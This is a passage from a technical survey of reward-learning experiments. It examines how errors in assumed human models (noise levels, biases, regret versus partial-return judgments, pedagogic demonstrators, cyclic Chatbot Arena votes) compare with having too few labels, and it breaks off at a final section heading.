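- **Algorithm 2** has no known rewards and assumes that the person is close to optimal. The learner first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner and makes a first guess at the rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

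Both algorithms need a great deal of data. In each of 8,000 random 14-by-14 gridworlds, the learner received the person's whole policy, meaning what they would do in every square. Algorithm 1 used 7,000 of these with known rewards and inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 used all 8,000 without rewards, plus 7,000 simulated policies of an optimal planner.

The experiments used six kinds of simulated demonstrator. One was optimal, one was myopic, one was overconfident about where a move would lead, and one was underconfident about it. The other two were hyperbolic discounters, a naive one that gave in to nearby temptations and a sophisticated one that anticipated them and took a detour. Each kind had two versions, one that always took the action it thought best and one that made Boltzmann choices.

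For comparison, two other learners used the same network, but one trained it to imitate an optimal planner and the other a Boltzmann planner, and neither changed that assumption afterwards. A fifth learner replaced the network with an exact planner, a smoothed form of the standard calculation of the best plan. The table shows the true reward earned by acting on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two columns are averages calculated from the paper's individual scores.

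| Learner | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with Boltzmann noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, Algorithm 1 | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, Algorithm 2 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Among the learners that used the network, learning the human model beat assuming one on average. But Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit was much smaller than the loss from using a network. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98.1%, while Algorithm 1 scored 86.9% and Algorithm 2 scored 86 to 88%, depending on the version.

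The table supports them for demonstrators without noise. There, learning the bias gained essentially nothing over assuming that people were optimal, and the exact planner was about nine points better than any network, even though its assumption was wrong for five of the six demonstrators. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner fell to 48.1% and Algorithm 1 led it by 44 points.

Noise also did much more harm than systematic bias. For the network that assumed an optimal person, none of the five biases alone brought the score below 82.8%, but adding Boltzmann noise to an otherwise optimal demonstrator cut it from 87.3% to 8.5%. Assuming an optimal person is again a case of overestimating β, and the most extreme one. The study doesn't compare Algorithm 1 with the obvious alternative, an exact Boltzmann planner with a fitted β, which has one unknown instead of a whole network of them.

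It is hard to tell how much of the network's loss was sampling error, because every experiment used the same 8,000 policies. Some of the loss may have come from the network's design, since it performed only ten rounds of updating. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah recalled that this was probably too few for it to represent optimal planning exactly, and more data can't fix that limitation.

The study also shows how badly predictive accuracy can mislead. When the learner skipped the step of first imitating an optimal planner, and fitted the network and rewards together from scratch, it earned an average of 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet for all twelve demonstrators, it was the best of the learners at predicting their actions on new maps. For the optimal demonstrator it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for Algorithm 2 and 25.7% for the exact planner, which had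 the highest reward. (Several actions are often equally good, which holds accuracy down.)

Shah had become more sympathetic to the Boltzmann model by the time of the interview. On this view, a human model needs to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one. Shah still expected the simplification to require more data, and probably to lead to the wrong reward when people make systematic mistakes.

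### Labellers who give wrong answers

Fitting a human model requires either known rewards or strong assumptions, and most work on pairwise comparisons doesn't fit one. It uses the Bradley–Terry model and relies on labelling errors averaging out. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built a set of simulated labellers in *B-Pref* to test this. In two of the tasks a simulated robot walks, and in the other two a robot arm moves objects. The labeller compares short clips, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments.

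The baseline labeller always picks the clip with the higher true reward. The others each change one thing:

- **Stoc** follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1.
- **Mistake** gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
- **Myopic** gives each step of a clip 0.9 times the weight of the step after it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.
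- **Skip** refuses to answer if neither clip is good enough.
- **Equal** calls it a tie if the clips are nearly as good as each other.

The learners could receive up to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons in the walking tasks, and up to 10,000 or 20,000 in the robot-arm tasks. Lee and colleagues tested two methods, and both often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake, the two labellers that give random wrong answers, but did fairly well with Skip and Equal. In the four-legged robot task, Skip and Equal were more useful than the labeller that was always correct.

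Stoc and Mistake both produce wrong labels, but *Residual Reward Models* (2025) explains that a Stoc labeller errs mainly on close comparisons, while a Mistake labeller errs equally often on easy and hard ones, in a way that no reward can account for. The learner assumes the rule that Stoc follows, so apart from any limits of the learner's network, Stoc does harm only through sampling error.

Mistake is a fairly mild case of misspecification. The better clip still wins 90% of the time, so with enough labels the learner can get the order right. But the labels contain no information about how much better that clip is, because it wins at the same rate whether it is slightly or vastly better.

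More labels can compensate for random mistakes, up to a point. If a tenth of labels are wrong, the majority of three labels for the same pair is correct about 97% of the time. If 40% are wrong, reaching 95% takes about 65 labels. *TREND* (2025) tested methods with a fixed number of labels. When 40% of the labels were wrong, PEBBLE, one of the two methods tested in B-Pref, failed completely, and a method that tried to filter out the bad labels succeeded about 40% of the time. *TREND* also found that 36.4% of labels were wrong when an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did the labelling.

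When labels contradict the official reward in more than 50% of comparisons, collecting more of them makes the reward error worse. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels did so in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another, both from a simulated pen-manipulation task. The paper treats this as noise. But random mistakes alone can't push the rate above 50%, so if the datasets are large, the labellers were probably judging the clips by something other than the official reward.

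Lee and colleagues tried a simple correction for the Mistake labeller, training on softened labels that treated each answer as 95% certain. In a test on one walking task with 500 comparisons, the gain was marginal. Softened labels limit the learner's confidence in every answer but don't identify which answers were mistakes.

The choice of comparisons can matter as much as their number. With a budget of 2,000 comparisons, B-Pref's learner did better when it queried pairs it was uncertain about than when it queried random pairs, even though more of the answers were ties. *SENIOR* (2025) reports a method that learned to operate a door lock almost perfectly from 250 comparisons, while other methods needed 1,000 or more.

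### Misjudged noise compared with fewer labels

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of both errors. Its learner combines four types of feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, five-point ratings and stops, where a supervisor halts the robot once it has done too badly. Each type has its own human model with its own noise level. In the main gridworld experiments, the learner received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration.

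To test misspecification, they made the simulated people much noisier than the learner assumed. The labellers who made comparisons had β = 0.01, while the learner assumed 5. For demonstrations, the true value was 0.1 and the assumed value was 10. They also added noise to the ratings, which the learner didn't account for, and made supervisors 20 times less inclined to stop the robot than the learner assumed.

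They also ran correctly specified versions with only 64 items of feedback in total, which allows a rough comparison. The scores are true returns, where 100 is close to optimal and 0 is random behaviour.

| Feedback and grid | Full data, correct noise level | 64 items, correct noise level | Full data, misjudged noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four types, "cliff" | 100.0 | 61.9 | 43.2 |
| All four types, "sparse" | 100.0 | 52.9 | 50.0 |
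| All four types, "trap" | 95.3 | 46.3 | 53.8 |
| Stops only, "cliff" | 84.1 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Stops only, "sparse" | 90.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| Stops only, "trap" | 46.1 | 41.7 | 46.1 |

With all four types, cutting the data to a sixth did about as much harm as misjudging all the noise levels. With stops alone, cutting the data to a quarter did at least as much harm as misjudging how readily the supervisor stops the robot. Each score is an average of ten runs, and many have standard errors above ten points, so small differences between the last two columns mean little. The runs with 64 items also had an advantage, because the researchers searched for the best way to divide the items among the types and could include up to 16 demonstrations instead of one.

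The last column mixes the two errors. A labeller with β = 0.01 chooses almost at random. Given two clips whose average reward per step differs by 1, they pick the better one 50.25% of the time. Even a learner using the correct β would need about 160,000 comparisons before the estimated gap was twice its standard error. The learner in this experiment had 64. Some of the loss therefore comes from too little information in the data, and a perfect human model would not have removed that part.

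Demonstrations provide better evidence that the wrong noise level itself did harm. When only the demonstration was noisier than assumed, the learner with all four types scored 38.1 on the cliff grid. Learners with correct noise levels, no demonstration and only two of the other three types scored between 72 and 92. On the sparse grid, the learner with all four types scored 50, compared with 71 to 85 for those without a demonstration. On both grids, it would have done better to discard the demonstration. On the trap grid it scored 73, within the other learners' range of 64 to 90.

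A single demonstration by someone moving almost at random thus outweighed 384 other pieces of feedback, because the learner treated that person as nearly optimal. Misjudging the noise in any one of the other types (comparisons, ratings or stops) did far less harm, and the learner kept at least 90% of its original score on every grid.

Baur and colleagues report EPIC distance only for runs with correct noise levels, so their results don't show how much misjudged noise changed the inferred reward itself. For the learner with all four types, reducing the data to 64 items increased the distance from 0.481 to 0.631 on the cliff grid and from 0.383 to 0.565 on the sparse grid. On the trap grid it fell slightly, from 0.520 to 0.478, although the return halved.

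## Experiments with people pursuing a reward they were given

Researchers can tell a person what to aim for, such as landing a spacecraft on a particular pad or earning as many points as possible. If the person accepts the goal, researchers know their reward, which otherwise couldn't be looked up, and can measure the error in the inferred reward without knowing the person's biases.

### A simulator built from ten players

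Hong and colleagues asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game from their simulations. The people played a simpler version with a fixed set of actions, whereas the simulated players could vary the force of each thruster. The unknown reward was again the pad's horizontal position. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. A learner that assumed skilled play would tend to place the pad too close to the crash site.

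Hong and colleagues then pooled all ten people's play, trained a policy to imitate it (behaviour cloning), and used this clone as the demonstrator in place of the people. The learner's human model followed the clone with probability α and a near-optimal player otherwise. As α rose, the policy divergence and the reward error both fell, and a small divergence never came with a very large reward error. The result was similar when they kept the learner's model near-optimal and instead varied how often the demonstrator followed the clone.

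The "human" in this experiment is a simulator built from the play of ten people. Researchers can draw as many actions from it as they like, so a shortage of human play doesn't appear as sampling error in the reward. The shortage instead affects how closely the simulator resembles the ten players, which the experiment doesn't measure.

Pooling players' data also changes the behaviour the learner is trained on. If one player always fires the thrusters too early and another always fires too late, a clone trained on both may do either at random. Its behaviour is then noisier and less consistently biased than either player's.

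Part of the result follows from the design, because raising α mixes more of the demonstrator's own behaviour into the learner's model, so the policy divergence has to fall. At α = 0.5 it can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, however badly the near-optimal player predicts what people do. At α = 1 the learner's model is exactly right. Someone improving a human model in practice can't add a measured share of the true behaviour, and fixing one error may introduce another. The experiment still shows that mistakes nobody designed can be as harmless as the simulated ones, at least in the favourable case where the model improves by mixing in true behaviour.

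### Fitting β to seven people

The user study in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* used people's answers directly. Ghosal and colleagues recruited seven people aged 21 to 58 and gave each five rewards to pursue, one at a time, in the coloured grid from the simulations. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons per reward, for a total of 350 answers. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by giving people slippery controls.

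As in the simulations, the learner fitted β to a person's answers about four of the rewards, then used it to interpret that person's answers about the fifth. Repeating this for every reward and every person gave 35 trials.

The fitted β worked better than the default of 1 for demonstrations, but it hardly mattered for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. This fits the earlier finding that overestimating β does much more harm than underestimating it. The largest gain came when the learner also chose which kind of feedback to request, since it could then request comparisons from a person known to struggle with the controls.

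In the simulations, Ghosal and colleagues could compare the fitted learner with one that knew the simulated person's exact bias. Nobody can write down an exact model of a real person, so the user study shows that fitting β reduced the error but not how much misspecification remained. The 35 trials are also less informative than 35 independent trials would be, because they come from seven people, and one person who was unusually bad with the controls would affect five trials.

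### Two models of how people judge clips

Fitting β only changes how reliably the labeller is assumed to pick the better option. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) questioned the usual assumption about what makes an option better.

When labellers compare clips of behaviour, most learners assume that they add up the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues call this the partial return model. It is the Bradley–Terry model applied to whole clips:

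log odds of A over B = R(A) − R(B)

R(A) is the total reward within clip A. Their alternative, the regret-based preference model, assumes that labellers judge how good the decisions in each clip were:

D(A) = Σ (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a))

log odds of A over B = D(B) − D(A)

V\*(s) is the most reward that anyone could expect from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the most they could expect after taking action a there. Each term in the sum is what one move gives up compared with the best available move. D(A) is therefore the clip's total shortfall, and it is zero if every move is optimal. (Knox and colleagues call the shortfall "regret", but it measures the behaviour in the clip, not the policy that the learner ends up with.)

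Suppose a van receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its destination. Two clips start five steps from the destination and last two steps. The van drives towards the destination in clip A and away from it in clip B. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the partial return model predicts that labellers will choose each one half the time. But clip A ends three steps from the destination and clip B seven. Clip A has a shortfall of 0 and clip B a shortfall of 4, so the regret-based preference model predicts that labellers will choose A 98% of the time.

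If actions have predictable results, the shortfall simplifies to V\*(start) − R − V\*(end), where R is the total reward in the clip. The regret-based preference model then differs from the partial return model only in including where the clip starts and ends. If luck is involved, the models can also differ on a clip in which someone buys a winning lottery ticket. The partial return model scores the clip higher for the win, while the regret-based preference model scores it lower because buying the ticket was a bad decision.

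The regret-based preference model requires more from both labellers and the learner. Labellers have to recognise good moves, which is difficult in an unfamiliar task. The learner needs V\* and Q\* for every reward it considers, and calculating them exactly means solving the whole planning problem each time. To approximate these values, Knox and colleagues worked out optimal policies for many random rewards in advance, then used whichever policy did best under the reward being considered to estimate V\* and Q\*.

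### An ambiguity that more comparisons don't remove

Under the partial return model, the reward is also only partially identifiable. As in any Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant doesn't change the predicted choices, which here are between clips with the same number of steps. But in a task that ends when the van arrives, adding a constant to the reward for every step can reverse the goal. For example, changing the reward per step from −1 to 1 changes the best behavior from arriving as quickly as possible to never arriving.

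Knox and colleagues proved that this can't happen with the regret-based preference model. Given unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips, a learner recovers a reward with the correct optimal policies. They also found that including clips in which the task ends early, and assuming that everything after the end is worth zero, partly fixes the problem for the other model. They acknowledge that people may not see it this way, since a driver who finishes early might be glad to have time for something else.

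### Synthetic labels at seven dataset sizes

Knox and colleagues first tested each model on labels it had generated. They created 100 random grids in which a vehicle has to reach a destination, with various obstacles and rewards, and used clips three moves long. They counted a learner as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal.

| Comparisons | Near-optimal grids, regret-based preference model | Near-optimal grids, partial return model |
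|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

The regret-based preference model did better than the partial return model at every dataset size, with both noisy and noise-free labels, though with only three comparisons the difference could easily be due to chance. (The paper doesn't specify which kind of label the counts in the table are for.) A hundred labels from the regret-based model were as useful as a thousand from the partial return model. Still, the number of labels mattered more than which model produced them. Going from 3 to 3,000 comparisons raised the partial return model's successes by 50, while switching to the regret-based model at a fixed size added between 5 and 14.

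Both learners had the correct human model, so the gap comes from how much the two kinds of label reveal about the reward, not from misspecification. In some tasks, the partial return model's labels don't reveal enough, however many there are. In one test, entering a risky cell either earned 1,000 or lost 50, with equal probability. A labeller who follows the partial return model prefers a win to a safe ending and a safe ending to a loss, whether or not the gamble is worth taking on average. With 3,000 comparisons, the learner using this model failed to reach near-optimal performance in all ten grids, while the learner using the regret-based preference model succeeded in all ten.

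Knox and colleagues also tested misspecification directly by giving each learner the other model's labels. Each learner did best on labels from the model it assumed. Wrongly assuming the regret-based preference model, whose labels were more informative, led to worse performance than wrongly assuming partial return.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the milder of these two mistakes. If labellers judge clips by their shortfall and the learner assumes they are adding up rewards, the reward that fits best gives each move minus its own shortfall. When actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, this equals

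r(s, a, s′) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

which is the true reward plus potential shaping, with V\* in the role of Φ. It therefore ranks policies correctly, provided that something in the data rules out an added constant. A wrong human model can therefore do no harm in this case, even with unlimited data.

The exact match requires a reward flexible enough to score every move separately. Knox and colleagues' learners used a weighted sum of a few features, so they could only approximate this match. If actions have uncertain results, V\* also depends on the probabilities of those results, so the inferred reward may be wrong where those probabilities differ.

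### Fifty people and 1,812 comparisons

For the human experiment, Knox and colleagues used a ten-by-ten map with a delivery van. Reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Coins were worth $1, and roadblocks cost $1. People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk read the rules, practised driving, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. They could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't tell.

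Of the 143 people who took part, the researchers excluded 58 who did badly on a test of the rules and 35 who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 comparisons.

Knox and colleagues randomly divided these comparisons into equal parts and trained a learner of each type on each part. The p-values below come from a paired test of the two models' scores.

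| Comparisons per learner | Learners of each type | Near-optimal performance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,812 | 1 | Both models | – |
| 906 | 2 | Both models, every time | – |
| About 362 | 5 | Both models, every time | 0.043 |
| About 181 | 10 | Both models, every time | 0.028 |
| About 91 | 20 | More often with the regret-based preference model | 0.007 |
| About 36 | 50 | More often with the regret-based preference model | 0.003 |
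| About 18 | 100 | More often with the regret-based preference model | 0.076 |

With 181 or more comparisons, the choice of model made little practical difference. The regret-based preference model scored higher in all but three cases, but both models scored above 0.9. With 91 or fewer, the regret-based model made success more likely. In this task, collecting more labels made up for a less accurate human model.

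That worked only because of which clips people had compared. Knox and colleagues collected the data in two batches. The first had 1,437 comparisons, almost four-fifths of the total. In each pair, both clips had the same number of moves before the task ended. Trained on the first batch, the partial return model scored −12.7, far worse than random behaviour, while the regret-based preference model scored 0.999. Knox and colleagues collected the second batch purely to help the partial return model. When they left out only the comparisons with early endings, its score was −12.7 again.

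The partial return model therefore did far better with 181 comparisons of the right kinds than with 1,437 of the wrong kinds. The failure with the larger set came mostly from partial identifiability, since synthetic labels that followed the partial return model exactly caused a similar problem. A researcher who saw only the first batch could easily have blamed the human model or asked for more labels, but more labels of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

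The learned rewards were also tested on 100 new maps with the same true reward. The two models did about equally well when trained on about 18, 181, 906 or 1,812 comparisons. With about 91 or 362 comparisons, the partial return model failed to reach near-optimal performance roughly twice as often as the other. Each model had only five learned rewards at 362 comparisons, so one or two poor ones could explain the gap there.

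### Predicting answers and inferring rewards

Knox and colleagues also measured how well each model, given the true reward, predicted people's answers. The partial return model typically assigned a probability of about 54% to the answer a person gave, and the regret-based preference model about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. These percentages are converted from the paper's loss figures. Ties lower both because neither model can predict a tie.

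A more flexible model, with separate weights for the start of the clip, the rewards within it and its end, reached about 58%. People gave the start only about half as much weight as the other two, whereas the regret-based preference model requires all three weights to be the same size. That model is therefore also misspecified, though less so than the partial return model.

Yet at every dataset size, rewards learned with the regret-based preference model led to near-optimal performance at least as often as those learned with the more flexible model. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, made no difference to the three models' predictions.

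*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a later study in the same line of work, tests three ways to reduce misspecification by getting people to answer as the assumed model predicts, including training them to do so. This could be useful even if the assumed model describes untrained people poorly, because the partial return model is simpler to learn with and much existing research relies on it.

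Training of this kind should change how people express what they want without changing what they want. Researchers can easily check this if they supplied the reward. If people judge by their own preferences, they might adopt the trainer's idea of a good clip, and researchers couldn't detect the change because nobody would know the true reward.

### Whether people are teaching

People who know that a robot is watching may try to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether a robot should assume that they are teaching. A literal person simply does the task well, while a pedagogic person chooses demonstrations that make the reward easy to infer.

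In one example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is fine but not whether walking on the grass is. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees someone use the pavement. The probability that grass is forbidden rises to 67% if the robot assumes the person is literal, and to 100% if it assumes they are pedagogic, because a pedagogic person would have used the grass if it were allowed.

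A robot that takes a teacher literally still learns the right thing, though with too little confidence, but it can become certain of something false if it mistakes a literal person for a teacher.

Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff:

1. With a pedagogic person, the robot that assumes teaching does at least as well as the literal robot, because it has the correct human model.
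2. The literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, assuming that attempts to teach it don't backfire.
3. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the robot that assumes teaching, because now the literal robot has the correct human model.

Steps 2 and 3 together imply that taking a teacher literally is never worse than taking a literal person for a teacher.

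To test this on people, Milli and Dragan used data from an experiment that Ho and colleagues published in 2016. Sixty people recruited online moved through grids with a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours could be safe or lose the player 2 points, so there were eight possible rewards. Everyone earned two cents per point. One group only had to do the task. The other group knew that a learner would see their demonstrations and that they would also be paid for the learner's points. Some people in this second group visited several safe colours or looped repeatedly over safe tiles, which a literal person has no reason to do.

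Milli and Dragan scored each robot by how often it picked the correct reward out of the eight. As the proof predicts, assuming that people were teaching when they were literal was significantly worse than the opposite mistake. The robot that assumed people were literal also did slightly better with people who had been told to teach, but that difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers, the robot that assumed teaching did better, which is the reverse of the order found with real people.

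One explanation is that not everyone who was told to teach did so. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of that group better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for about 90% of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with 70% teachers, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. But the robot that assumed teaching would still have beaten the literal robot at 90%, so people must also have departed from the pedagogic model in ways that nobody identified.

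A mixture of the two models predicted people's actions far better than either did alone, but using it didn't make the robot's inferences more accurate. Knox and colleagues' more flexible model had the same disappointing result. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show how a better predictor can be a worse basis for inference. There are two equally likely rewards and three possible behaviours, and nine observations:

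| | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed under reward A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Observed under reward B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 1, probability under A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, probability under B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, probability under A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, probability under B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as Model 2 does, because it is right that people with reward B usually choose behaviour 3. That doesn't help with inference, since both models already treat behaviour 3 as proof of reward B. Only behaviour 2 is ambiguous. Model 1 treats it as equally likely under either reward, so it gives the three true rewards behind it a joint probability of (1/2)³, or 0.125. Model 2 correctly takes behaviour 2 as evidence for B and gives them (1/3) × (2/3)², or 0.148. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3,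 which would reverse the result.)

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the learner that predicted well but inferred the reward badly had fitted the reward and the human model together. Here the true rewards are known when the human models are compared, and the model that predicts better is still worse at inferring rewards.

### Limits of the design

These experiments are small, and their participants are not typical. Hong et al. got their demonstrations from colleagues at Berkeley. Knox et al. excluded almost two-thirds of the people they tested, partly for preferring a clip that scores very badly under the given reward. Researchers can't filter people this way when the reward still has to be learned, so the labels would probably be worse.

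The tasks were also very simple. The unknown reward was the position of a landing pad, the values of four colours, six weights on a delivery map, or one of eight combinations of safe and dangerous tiles. The 181 comparisons that were enough for the delivery van therefore don't show how many it would take to learn a reward with thousands of parameters.

The design depends on people adopting the reward they are given. Ghosal and colleagues say their method assumes that researchers can "incept" a reward into someone's head, and that this kind of calibration has worked well with a driving simulator but may be difficult elsewhere. If someone keeps pursuing their own goal, researchers will record an error even when the learner has inferred that goal correctly. For instance, a labeller who thinks hitting a sheep is much worse than losing $50 would look biased.

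Payment can encourage people to pursue the reward they were given. Ho and colleagues paid people for every point, whereas Knox and colleagues paid everyone a flat $5, so their labellers lost no money by ignoring the dollar values in the instructions. But payment doesn't guarantee that people follow instructions, since three in ten of those paid to teach behaved more like people who were simply doing the task.

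People who do adopt a given reward may still use it differently than they would use their own. The delivery labellers had just read a list of prices and could answer many of the questions by arithmetic. Someone deciding which of two answers they prefer has no such list, so their choices may be noisier or depend more on how the question is worded. An experiment that supplies the reward can't measure that difference.

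## Human votes on language-model answers

On the website Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models, and vote for the better answer. One public release contains 1.8 million of these votes. AI developers use similar comparisons to train reward models, which are neural networks that score answers. They then train language models to write answers that earn high scores.

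Human votes on language-model answers are plentiful, but researchers don't assign the voters a reward to pursue, so they have no true reward to check an estimate against. They have to look for indirect signs of error, such as votes that contradict each other more than chance would explain, or reward models that fail on answers designed to expose a bias.

### When voters miss something

A Bradley–Terry learner that sees an even split of votes concludes that the two answers are about equally good. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing points out another possibility, which is that one answer contains a serious mistake that most voters don't notice. Xing's model of a vote is

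log odds of A over B = η + β·(R(A) − R(B))

R is the reward a voter would assign after careful thought. The multiplier β measures how much of the difference in R between two answers voters notice, and it can vary from pair to pair. The term η covers any tendency unrelated to the reward, such as a habit of choosing the first answer. If η is zero and β is the same for every pair, this is the Bradley–Terry model with R rescaled.

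Uneven attention can put the wrong answer on top even if most voters are right about every pair. In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0:

| Pair | True gap | β | Votes for the better answer | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

If each pair gets the same number of votes, the fit ranks the answers by their overall share of wins. B wins 64% of its votes, because C's faults are obvious next to B, while A wins only 60%. B therefore ranks first, and more votes would only increase the statistical confidence in that ranking.

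A more sophisticated learner can't fix this using the votes alone. Xing proved that for any set of rewards, some values of η reproduce the votes exactly. Even if η is zero and β is known, the number of votes needed to tell which answer is better grows with 1/β², so halving the attention β roughly quadruples it, and at β = 0 no number of votes is enough.

There is some direct evidence that β varies from person to person. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gaps are known. Estimates of β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap, so response times give information about the size of a gap that a single choice doesn't. Judging angles is much simpler than judging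 language-model answers, though.

### Cycles in Arena votes

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of A over C equal the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C. But in the example above, the two sides are 0.4 and 2.4. Contradictions like this are called cycles, and one can detect them without knowing the true reward.

Xing looked for cyclic preferences in 57,477 Arena votes. After dropping ties and model pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Xing split the log odds of one model beating another into a part that a single score per model can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total squared log odds.

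Sampling noise can also produce cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across the simulated sets and reached the observed share in only 0.8% of them (p = 0.008). The real votes are therefore unlikely to have come from a process that gives each language model a single score.

The misfit is small. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote compared with the observed win rates, or about 0.0013 bits after a rough correction for noise. An error of 0.0013 bits corresponds to being wrong about a win rate near 50% by roughly two percentage points. (Xing also proved that for small log odds the loss, in natural units, is about an eighth of the average squared cyclic part. That rule predicts 0.0038 bits here.)

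Xing's test statistic for the misfit was 70.6. Sampling noise alone would give 43 on average, one for each independent cycle, so noise accounts for about 61% of the misfit at an average of 203 votes per pair. The noise part stays at 43 however many votes there are, while the remaining 27.6 should grow in proportion to the votes. The two parts would be equal at about 316 votes per pair, and at 2,000 votes per pair noise would be 14% of the total. These figures are rough because the 27.6 has a standard error of about 14. Within one standard error, the two parts could become equal anywhere from 210 to 640 votes per pair.

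The result held with minimum vote counts of 50 and 200 per pair, but weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Inattention is only one possible cause. If programmers and poets rank the models differently, pooling their votes can create cycles even if each group follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) also reports that Arena win rates don't fit a total ordering of the models, although GPT-4 beat every other model in the selection. Noise could also cause some of this mismatch.

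The most important limitation is that a consistent bias produces no cycle. Suppose C writes long answers and voters like length, which adds 0.5 to C's log odds against every opponent. The log odds of A over C and of B over C both fall by 0.5, so the sums still agree. The fitted score for C is 0.5 too high, but the model fits perfectly. The 0.0013 bits therefore measure only the misspecification that makes votes inconsistent with each other. A shared taste for long or confident answers could cause a much larger error without affecting the test.

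### Near-copies

Xing's account predicts that votes should be closer to even when answers are hard to tell apart. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for closely related models in the full release of 1.8 million votes on 129 models. For example, the larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%.

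The fitted multiplier on the log odds, relative to pairs of unrelated models, was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A smaller release of newer votes gave results in the same direction, with more uncertainty.

One explanation is that related models share quirks. A voter who dislikes a certain tone dislikes it in both answers, so the dislike cancels out and the vote depends on the remaining differences. If the random parts of a voter's two judgements have correlation ρ for related models and zero for unrelated ones, the multiplier is about 1/√(1 − ρ), so a multiplier of 1.37 implies a correlation of about 0.47.

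Inattention may still contribute, since 44% of votes between versions of the same model were ties, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Voters who saw no difference may have declared a tie, leaving the decisive votes to those who saw one. Including the ties reduced the multiplier for versions to 1.21. Xing had also noticed that the strongest cycles tended to involve closely related models, but attached no importance to it.

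Bakshi and colleagues also compared the two errors for a company that wants to know whether its new model beats its old one. In simulations based on their fitted model, about 260 direct votes between the two were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Indirect votes, which compare them with other models, left the estimate 2.5 points off no matter how many there were. Since sampling error falls with the square root of the number of votes, direct votes would reach 2.5 points at about 375. A company with fewer direct votes than that but plenty of indirect ones would get a better estimate from the misspecified model.

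Their whole dataset gives a similar number. Across 2,650 pairs with an average of about 430 decisive votes each, the results varied 1.71 times as much as sampling noise would produce. By the same arithmetic as for Xing's test, sampling noise and all other sources would contribute equally to the variation at about 600 votes per pair. Some of the extra variation may come from people who voted many times, so the misfit could be smaller.

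Correcting for related models changed no model's score by more than 8 points on Arena's Elo scale, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. Sampling error can still matter at the top of the table. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing very few votes can change which models rank highest. Even precise scores may not settle the order of two models that are nearly tied.

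### More labels and better labels

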